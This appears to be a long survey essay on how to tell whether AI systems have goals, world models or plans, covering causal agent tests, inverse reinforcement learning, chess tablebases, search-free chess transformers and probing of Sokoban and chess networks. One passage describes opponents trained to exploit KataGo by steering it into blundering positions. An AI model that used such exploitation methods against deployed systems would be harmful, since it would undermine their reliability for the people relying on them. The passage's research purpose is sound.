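Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism that specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for utility is q, and the mechanism for the decision is the mouse's rule for choosing. The tester changes either p or q, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the changes should change its rule in both cases.

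To find out which outcomes the mouse wants for their own sake, the tester cuts links in the graph. One cut gives the mouse the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to p, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The tester also cuts the link from D to X, so that the mouse's decision no longer affects its position. If the mouse's rule still responds to q, the reason can't be what the decision achieves.

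The same approach could help with the chess policy that always reaches won endgames. A tester could change the rules so that those endgames no longer led to victory, then check whether the policy still played toward them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph of decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from those of other agents.
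- Every agent makes the best choice in every situation, whatever mechanisms the tester changes.
- An agent always breaks ties between equally good rules in the same way.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The tester can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem therefore shows how to locate ideal agents in a system, provided that nothing else in the system adapts as they do. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer for a trained network that often makes mistakes. Kenton and colleagues note that the procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, but it may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

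### Frozen policies and retrained ones

A thermostat isn't an agent by itself under this definition, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they similarly count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The learned policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights no longer change.

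A tester has to say whether a test is of the frozen network or of the training process, because the two can give different results. The CoinRun network, for example, has no memory and receives only the current image. If a tester swapped the effects of the left and right buttons without changing the picture, the frozen network could not detect the swap. It would press the same buttons as before and run the wrong way. Retraining it with the swapped buttons should produce a network that plays well again.

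A policy with fixed weights can still adapt its behaviour if it receives information about the change. A network with memory could press a button, see the character move the wrong way, and use the other button for the rest of the level. A language model could read a description of an altered grid before choosing a move. If such a policy adapts appropriately, it passes a version of the test that the CoinRun network must fail.

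Whether the test finds an agent also depends on how the tester draws the causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their mouse, which sees where the cheese is, has essentially the same causal structure as the mouse in *Discovering Agents*. But the procedure finds an agent only if the tester has labelled some variables as mechanisms, and *Discovering Agents* does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. Going to the cheese counts as adapting the policy if the cheese's location is treated as a mechanism, but as following the existing policy if the location is treated as ordinary input.

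### Designing environments to identify a goal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much a tester can learn about a system's reward by choosing the environments in which to observe the system. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the system has one fixed reward, which depends only on the state it reaches, and that it behaves optimally for that reward in every environment. The tester knows how each environment works and, in the simplest version, sees the system's whole policy in each one.

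No choice of environments can rule out a constant reward or reveal a reward's scale and zero point. Amin and Singh set these ambiguities aside and show that a tester who can choose what every action does in every state can resolve the rest.

The tester first looks for the states with the highest and lowest rewards. In each environment, the tester pairs the states and gives the system two actions, one that stays in the current state and one that switches to the other state in the pair. The system's choice shows which state has the higher reward, and that state goes on to the next round. With 1,024 states, the tester needs ten rounds to find the best state and another ten to find the worst.

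The tester then sets the best state's value at 1 and the worst state's at 0. In every other state, the system can either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to one of those two. If it rejects a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best state but accepts one with a 75 per cent chance, the current state's value must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further environment halves the range for every state at once, so ten more determine every value to within about a thousandth. The whole procedure takes about 30 environments, and this number grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

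Testers can rarely change everything about an environment, so Amin and Singh also consider a tester who can only add or remove walls in a maze. If the system always takes the shortest route to square x, an observer can't tell whether it also values square y, which lies on some of those routes. By moving the walls, the tester might find that the system goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. This would show that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

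Amin and Singh tested this approach in simulated 10 by 10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When the best single-maze method estimated these values, its largest error on any square averaged more than 5. Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

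The theorem assumes that the system has a goal, so it can't be used to show that it has one. It does suggest how to refute that assumption. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the only fixed reward that fits is one that values all three equally.

The assumption that the system is optimal in every environment is hard to satisfy with a trained network. A frozen network may not detect that its actions have new effects, so its choices would reflect the old effects. A tester could retrain the network in every environment, but the results would then mostly reveal the training reward, which the engineers already know. Amin and Singh's method suits a frozen network best when the changes are visible and similar to those in its training, such as new walls in a maze.

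### What a capable agent must have learned

If a policy keeps succeeding when its environment changes, it must have some information about how that environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a way to extract this information from the policy's choices as a causal world model. Such a model specifies how variables in the environment affect each other, and so what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

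The method relies on a "policy oracle", which returns the best policy for any intervention the tester chooses. The tester must know the utility function, and the interventions must change which decision is best. The tester mixes two interventions in different proportions to find the point at which the best decision switches.

The icy grid shows why this works. Suppose the tester doesn't know q, the chance that the cheese is on the right. The tester uses the real environment in a fraction w of trials and puts the cheese on the left in the rest. The cheese is then on the right with probability wq. With p at 0.75, the mouse should switch sides when wq passes 0.5. If it switches when w is 5/9, q must be 0.9, so the tester can learn q from the mouse's choices.

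A policy oracle provides a separate policy for each intervention, so it could be a process that trains a new policy from scratch in each changed environment instead of a single frozen network. In that case, the information might come from the new training rather than from the original network.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as part of their input. If such a policy performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals, its choices contain enough information to simulate the environment. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the original theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the policy can see the current state in full and can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes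 that the policy is deterministic and can achieve all goals up to a depth of n, where depth is how far ahead a goal requires the policy to look. The error in the extracted model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making the goals 100 times deeper cuts the error by a factor of ten. The 2026 paper extends the result to partially observable environments, stochastic policies and less general agents.

In a simplified example, a tester asks a policy to cross an icy square 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, slipping at most k times or slipping more than k times. If the chance of slipping is 0.25, a good policy should choose "more than k" when k is well below 25 and "at most k" when k is well above 25. The value of k at which the policy's choice changes, divided by 100, gives an estimate of the chance of slipping.

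*General agents contain world models* contrasts its theorem with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The theorem therefore doesn't help a tester who knows neither the goal nor the system's beliefs. It also doesn't apply to the CoinRun network, which receives no goal as input.

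The theorem shows that somebody who could set the policy enough goals could reconstruct a world model, but not that the policy uses such a model to choose its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including learned simulators and models that generate video. A network can contain a world model in the theorem's sense without containing a part that simulates the future.

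### From past behaviour to new situations

A system that acts on a world model may still be hard to predict in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that such a model guides the system's behaviour and derive bounds on what the system might do in environments where nobody has observed it. They present these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

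Suppose a lamp has always shone on the side of the grid where the cheese is, and a mouse has always gone to the lit side. The mouse may have learned that cheese turns the lamp on, or that the lamp brings cheese. The tester then switches on the lamp by hand while the mouse watches. Under the first model, the lamp is no longer evidence of where the cheese is. Under the second, the mouse should still go to the lit side. The mouse's past behavior fits both models, so it doesn't settle which prediction to make, even if everyone agrees that the mouse wants cheese.

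The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has criticised relying on the intentional stance. Even if treating a system as an agent has predicted its behaviour in every situation so far, that alone doesn't explain why the predictions worked, so it gives little reason to expect them to work in a very different situation. Shah thinks arguments about what a system will do there need something more, such as evidence about how it works inside or about the kinds of policy that training tends to produce.

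One reply is that a goal-based model should be accepted only after it correctly predicts behavior in new situations. "Get the coin" would have failed this stricter standard. But testers can check only the situations they think of creating. "Move right" passed the test with the permeable wall, but that is little evidence that it would predict behavior in a level where the path to the end first leads left.

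### When a failed prediction counts against agency

Go programs are a harder case because they play far better than any human but can still lose in ways that look absurd. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won by leading KataGo into positions where the program blundered badly, such as by failing to protect a large group of stones, rather than by playing Go well in the usual sense. Later defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat the defended programs.

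Someone who assumed that KataGo wanted to win and knew how to do so would have predicted that it would save its stones. This prediction failed, which could mean that KataGo has no goal of winning, has a slightly different goal, or misjudges certain positions. Langosco and colleagues' test does not distinguish lacking the goal of winning from misjudging positions. It classifies a policy as a device if the policy's behaviour in a new environment becomes too disorganised for any goal to predict, and it might classify a hopelessly lost person the same way.

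KataGo's play in other positions helps to decide between these explanations. If it plays to win in almost all of them, and resumes doing so as soon as the danger is obvious, a mistaken judgement explains the blunder better than the absence of a goal. The CoinRun network, by contrast, ran past the coin even when the coin was in plain view and the network clearly had the skill to reach it, and another goal predicted where it went instead.

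Still, a tester can't excuse every failure as a mistaken belief, or no failure would count against an agent model. The excuse has to improve the model's predictions. Suppose an agent model gives each blunder a probability of one in a thousand, which is a log loss of about ten bits. Adding "and it misjudges the safety of groups with this shape" makes the model 200 bits longer but reduces the loss to one bit per blunder. The addition saves nine bits per blunder, so after 23 blunders it has saved more bits than it added. It also predicts where the next blunder will occur, which the tester can check by setting up new positions. If every blunder needed its own excuse, the agent model would gain nothing from the excuses.

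The failure is better evidence about the program's ability to adapt. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. A human professional who lost this way would probably watch for the same trap in the next game. The frozen program can lose to it repeatedly, even if "it is trying to win" remains the best short description of how it plays.

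## Different mechanisms that play the same moves

Changing the environment can distinguish two policies only if they would act differently in some situation. Connect Four is small enough for two very different programs to play it perfectly. One searches possible continuations before every move, and the other looks up its move in a precomputed table. If both break ties between equally good moves in the same way, they make the same move in every position, so a tester can't tell them apart by changing the position.

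### What no change of environment can reveal

Two systems, with policies π₁ and π₂, are behaviourally equivalent if

π₁(a | h) = π₂(a | h) for every action a and every possible history h

This includes histories that would never arise in ordinary use. Now put one of the systems in an environment μ, which gives the probability of each new input x. The probability of a whole run is

P(run) = Π μ(x_t | h_t) · π(a_t | h_t, x_t)

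where h_t is the history before step t, and Π means a product over all the steps. Replacing π₁ with π₂ changes none of the factors, so both systems produce every run with the same probability. An intervention on the environment replaces μ with something else, but the factors for the two systems still match. Any score calculated from output probabilities is therefore the same for both systems, however many environments the tester tries. A score calculated from recorded runs can differ only by luck.

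This result covers MEG, the intention quotient and the posterior in *Agents and Devices*. It holds even with the speed prior, because that prior uses the running times of the programs in the observer's mixture, not the system's own running time.

In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed a table that shows whether each Connect Four position is won, drawn or lost. The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core, and the table takes up 89.6 GB. Böck's search program took 9.2 seconds with the table, and 128 seconds without it, to confirm that the first player can force a win with the 41st disc. A tester could notice a difference like this with a stopwatch, unless a programmer hid it by adding a delay. The tester would do better to read the code, or to delete part of the table and see which program starts making mistakes.

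Behavioural equivalence is much stronger than agreement on a finite record. Suppose two chess programs choose different moves in 1 per cent of positions. The chance that they agree on 1,000 positions drawn at random is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a record of that size would almost certainly reveal the difference. If they differ in only one position in 10,000, the chance is about 90 per cent. A longer record or a well-chosen intervention, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, would probably reveal such a difference.

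### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used an imaginary lookup table to argue that behaviour alone doesn't make a system intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a person types something, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything.

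Block argues that ordinary judgements of intelligence already take mechanism into account. He describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones's chess looks brilliant until we learn how he does it. Jones and the machine both echo other people's intelligence, but Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple. An identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, even though it would echo nobody.

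*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processing. If so, Block has not described a machine that behaves correctly but has the wrong mechanism. Chess avoids this dispute because the rules determine which moves preserve a win.

### Perfect endgames by lookup

An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result, under perfect play, of every chess position with a small number of pieces. Programs compute it backwards from checkmate. For example, if White has a king and queen and Black has only a king, there are at most 37,200 ways to place the pieces, after allowing for symmetry. The program first finds every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then finds every position in which White can move to one of those, and then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a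 position already marked as a win for White. It repeats the last two steps, moving one move further from checkmate each time, until it finds no more wins. The remaining positions are draws.

Since captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, the smaller tables have to be built first. The existing tables cover the seven-piece endings, which have about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions according to *Op1*, an announcement by the chess website Lichess. In February 2026, Lichess released tables for another 5 × 10^14 positions with eight pieces. In each of these positions, a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose result is already in the tables. The new tables cover only 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in real games. *Tablebase revelations*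 (2026) reports a position in which the win takes 584 moves if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

To choose a move, a program looks up every position it could move to and picks the one with the best value. The values in the Lichess tables measure the distance to "conversion", meaning checkmate or a capture or promotion that keeps the win. Other tables measure the distance to checkmate. The choice of table affects how the program plays. In one position where White could checkmate on the second move, a program that minimises the distance to conversion captures a rook first and checkmates on the third move. A tester could attribute a different goal to each program, and each would fit an agent model better than most chess players do, because it would always choose one of the best moves for its goal.

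If these programs have any agency, it may lie in the computation that produced the tables. That computation works out the consequences of every move in every position, but it doesn't choose a move, which is also part of planning. The program that plays chooses a move by comparing consequences it looks up in the tables. If the tables stored the best moves instead, the program would play the same moves without comparing anything.

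The table doesn't contain a preference for winning either, since a program could use the same numbers to pick the worst move every time. The preference comes from the rule for choosing between values, which is perhaps one line of code. So the best candidate for an agent is the whole arrangement, including the program that builds the tables. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat supports this. If the rules changed to count stalemate as a win, the table-building program could produce new tables, while a program using the old ones would keep playing as before.

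Block said that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. That is harder to say of a tablebase, because nobody thought of the 584-move win. An exhaustive calculation found it, using a simple procedure that runs for a very long time.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Tables are feasible for endgames, but networks that play the whole game give stronger evidence about learned policies. Orseau and colleagues cite AlphaGo's policy network as one that invites the intentional stance even though it is "entirely reactive". The network plays Go at a high level without search, although the complete program also used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores selected continuations. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. But as with any agent model of Go,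 an observer can't predict a particular move from the goal without adding another strong program to find good moves.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million adjustable parameters. To play, it estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It compares moves, but no part of the program explicitly explores the positions that could follow them.

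The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also take greater advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

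The table compares it with other players. The ratings come from a tournament between the programs. A player rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64 per cent.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
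| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. But Leela's value network without search is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with search and solves slightly more puzzles. A tester who knew only how well a program played could not tell whether it searched. Search-free play has since improved. Ruoss and colleagues report that ChessFormer, a newer network from the Leela team, outperforms their networks at a similar size while using less computation.

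The transformer's training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, however many moves it took. In a completely won position, the network may therefore not distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and it can switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In a game against a person, a smaller version passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five. A program that searched using the same rounded values could also delay winning, so this weakness is better evidence about the training data than about whether the network plans, even though someone who assumed that the network was carrying out a plan to win would not expect it. A table that shows only wins, draws and losses would cause the same problem in chess, but not in Connect Four, where the board fills up and a player who preserves a win must eventually complete it.

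Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by sometimes using Stockfish to choose the move. When the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation matched, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The program's ratings therefore include the effect of sometimes using search to finish games it was already winning.

### A network and its copy

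Suppose engineers reward one network for winning at chess, then train a second to reproduce the first one's move probabilities. If the copy is perfect in every possible position, every behavioural test will have the same result for both, although the copy was never rewarded for winning. Anyone who calls only the original an agent must therefore appeal to its training history or to some internal difference. There may be no internal difference, since the engineers could have made the copy by duplicating the original's weights.

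Real copies are usually much less exact. Ruoss and colleagues' networks copy Stockfish imperfectly, and even the largest doesn't play as well. In tests with 9-million-parameter networks, the version that estimated the value of each move chose Stockfish's top move in 63 per cent of positions, and a version trained directly on Stockfish's top moves chose it in 57 per cent. Some of these differences don't affect how well the network plays, because several moves may be about equally good, but they would still let a tester tell it from Stockfish very quickly.

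A copy may also match the original on every training position but not elsewhere. If all its training positions came from human games, it might play differently in a strange position that no person would reach. A tester who finds such a position can check which goal better predicts each network's move there. This can show that the two networks differ, but not that an exact copy would lack the original's goal.

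### Whether anything is missing

Two players that always make the same moves are equally predictable, so on Dennett's view there is no further fact about which one really wants to win. But Dennett did put a condition on the mechanism when he discussed intelligence. Block reports that in a 1978 response to an earlier version of Block's paper, Dennett accepted the behavioural view provided the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which every extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed.

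Block replies that anyone who adds this proviso concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He also finds the proviso ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thought may only postpone it too.

Tablebases illustrate this dilemma. Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of legal positions by about 90, and Lichess says that complete eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". The tables only postpone the explosion, but for long enough to play every seven-piece ending perfectly. A program that searches also only postpones it, so the proviso does not clearly separate searching from looking things up.

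Block also imagines a computer that, rather like Nozick's Martians, predicts someone's answers by calculating the motion of every particle in their body. A longer conversation would mean solving the same equations for longer, which need not cause a combinatorial explosion. He thinks this computer is arguably unintelligent too, but admits that his argument for this is incomplete.

Even on Dennett's view, how the behaviour arises is a separate question. A reader can tell which of the two Connect Four programs searches from their code, but not from their moves.

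### What a compact network cannot be

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and a conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks agency consists in behaviour. But a tester who wants to know how a particular trained network works can ignore mechanisms that could not fit inside it.

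A complete table for chess could not fit inside any existing network. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* (Tromp) bases its estimate on a random sample of two million positions. That is about 1.8 × 10^36 positions for each of the transformer's 270 million parameters. Many of these positions contain unlikely collections of promoted pieces. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (Gourion, 2021) proves that there are fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal arrangements without promotion. That bound still gives about 1.5 × 10^29 arrangements per parameter.

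Compression shrinks these tables, but not nearly enough for a table of 4 × 10^37 chess positions to fit in the transformer. The new Lichess tables use about 1.1 bits per position. Böck's Connect Four table needs only about 0.16, given the roughly 4.53 × 10^12 possible positions reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). Even at 0.16 bits per position, the chess table would take about 6 × 10^36 bits. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the transformer holds fewer than 10^10 bits.

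But size alone doesn't rule out a table of only the training positions. At about 5 bits per move, the best moves for 530 million positions would take about 2.7 billion bits, less than a third of the transformer's capacity, not counting the space needed to look them up. The network's success in new positions is evidence against this smaller table. It solved 95.4 per cent of the test puzzles, getting every move right, though only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in the training data. Compactness and success in new positions are therefore evidence about mechanism, and together they rule out pure memorisation.

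This reasoning works only if the tester has enough unfamiliar positions and knows what the system includes. It would fail for Connect Four or seven-piece chess endings, because complete tables exist for both. It would also fail for a tiny program that secretly sends each position to Stockfish and repeats the answer, as Jones did with his grandmasters.

Ruling out a full table doesn't establish that the network plans. Böck's compression shows that there is no sharp line between a table and a rule. His table uses binary decision diagrams, which represent positions as a series of yes-or-no tests on the board and merge branches that lead to the same answers from then on. Each merged branch works like a small rule covering many positions. Taken much further, compression could turn the table into the rules of the game and a short program that searches to the end. That program would take up almost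 no space but could take an enormous amount of time to run. The table uses more memory and the search program uses more computation, and a trained network may fall anywhere between them.

The transformer might, for example, add up the results of many learned heuristics, such as how dangerous a knight is near an exposed king. It might instead calculate a few likely replies as information passes through its layers, or do both. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters, partly because extra layers might let a network carry out more steps of a search-like calculation. Networks with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent of a set of puzzles, and those with 16 solved 81.3 per cent. But networks with 4 layers did worse than those with 2, and those with 32 did no better than those with 16. Extra layers could also help a network build complicated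 heuristics out of simpler ones, so these results don't show whether any of the networks looks ahead.

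## Evidence of planning inside game-playing networks

Researchers can record and change every number a network computes, which lets them investigate whether it looks ahead or relies on heuristics (rules of thumb that judge a position by its present features). They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play a box-pushing puzzle, chess and a maze game.

### Reading a network and editing it

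One method is probing. A researcher runs the network on many positions, records its activations, and notes something that the network might be keeping track of, such as the direction in which a box will later move. The researcher then trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict this from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

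The activations contain the board position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the best move itself, even if the network had not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw board or on an untrained network's activations. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the network may not use.

The other method, causal editing, tests whether the network uses the information the probe finds. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running. In the simplest version, the researcher adds w_k to g, which raises the probe's score for answer k. If the network uses that information, its moves should change to match. Almost any large disturbance will change some moves, so the researcher also tries random edits of the same size for comparison.

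Editing activations gives the stronger evidence because it can show that they influence the network's moves in the way their label predicts. Unlike changing the environment, it can also distinguish two systems that behave identically. But an edit may put a network into a state that never arises in normal play, so a failed edit is hard to interpret.

### A box-pusher that improves by waiting

In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The character cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. It has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure.

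Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, after asking whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Their three behavioural signs of planning were coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, their network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 56 per cent for a network whose structure copied a standard planning algorithm. Their network also handled levels with seven boxes after training on four, with only a 3.5 per cent loss in performance.

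To test whether extra computing time helped the network, researchers held the character still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network kept computing during these steps and solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, which also had memory, did not improve with the extra steps.

One would expect this from a planner, but waiting might help for other reasons. The network mostly passes information between neighbouring squares, so extra steps also give information time to cross the board, which could help even a network that relied entirely on heuristics.

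### Plans that researchers can read and change

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design. They count a system as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the character would next step onto it and the direction in which the character would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, and had 160 parameters. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When the decoded answers were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded answers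 also became more accurate while the character waited, which helps to explain why waiting improves play.

Bush and colleagues designed levels for the editing experiment with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the character's route and 200 for a box's route, and made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

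| Layer edited | Character's route, probe vectors | Character's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success rates varied so much that some must have redirected the character often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route makes the long one more likely. The box edits in layer 3 are therefore the most convincing, since random vectors almost never worked there.

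In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test using standard difficult levels. They trained their own copy of the network and edited only the square where the character, box or target currently was. The table compares how well they could decode each quantity with how often editing it changed the moves to match. The decoding score, F1, is out of 100 and falls when a probe raises false alarms or misses real cases. In the best case, an edit counts as a success if any of the alternatives they tried took effect.

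| Decoded quantity | Decoding score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the character | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the information it decoded rarely had any effect. From the decoding scores alone, someone would have greatly overestimated how much of this information the network used in that form.

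Editing the character's direction also had little effect here, although similar edits worked over 90 per cent of the time for Bush and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Bush and colleagues edited many squares at once and used levels where the character walked a long way before reaching any boxes. Later work found that the plan for the character matters only when the character is not pushing a box.

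Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the character sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The circles seem to give the network more time to compute. Making the character wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the character took the same path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. A prediction-based test that scored each move against the shortest solution would count these circles as errors. A better agent model would have to include the time the network needs to compute.

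### How the network builds a route

Decoded arrows don't show how the network finds a route. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans came from selected examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism through the weights.

The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square of the board. In 59 of them, the activations mark future paths. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed down. The researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored and recomputed their values from the latest picture of the board, so the channels could respond to it but not carry a plan forward. The proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while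 erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

A route begins as a few marked squares beside each box and each target. At every pass, the network extends these marks forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, turning a route only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along any route that runs into an obstacle and erase the route's last few steps, so another route can replace it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

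Taufeeque and colleagues checked parts of this account by editing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. They also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which let a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

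This is strong evidence that the network computes routes before it moves and that those routes guide its moves. But the evidence comes from a single kind of network, whose channels match the board square by square, which makes a plan easy to store and find. Another network could plan in a form that nobody recognises. As Rajcic and Søgaard noted, systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so failing to find path channels in another network would be weak evidence that it doesn't plan.

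It is less clear whether the network compares the values of complete plans, as a chess program's search does. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not decode a value for each plan, and they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in that sense. The 2025 paper argues that the path activations work somewhat like values, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the strongest route.

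But these values don't include the length of a route, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The network usually prefers short routes because the marks from a nearby target reach the box first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Like the early queen moves in Dennett's example, the preference for short routes is not explicitly represented anywhere.

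Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal reasoning is much stronger than for a separately stored goal. The weights that start routes at targets may be the closest thing the network has to a preference for targets.

Finding a plan also doesn't settle whether the network is an agent. The Connect Four player that looks up its moves doesn't plan during play, but it scores the same on any prediction-based test as the player that finds the same moves by searching. A satellite navigation app compares routes and picks the fastest, but few people would call it an agent.

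### Looking ahead in chess

Planning is harder to detect in chess than in Sokoban. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, with the program's usual search switched off. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

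Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move and kept the about 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. If Leela's network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved.

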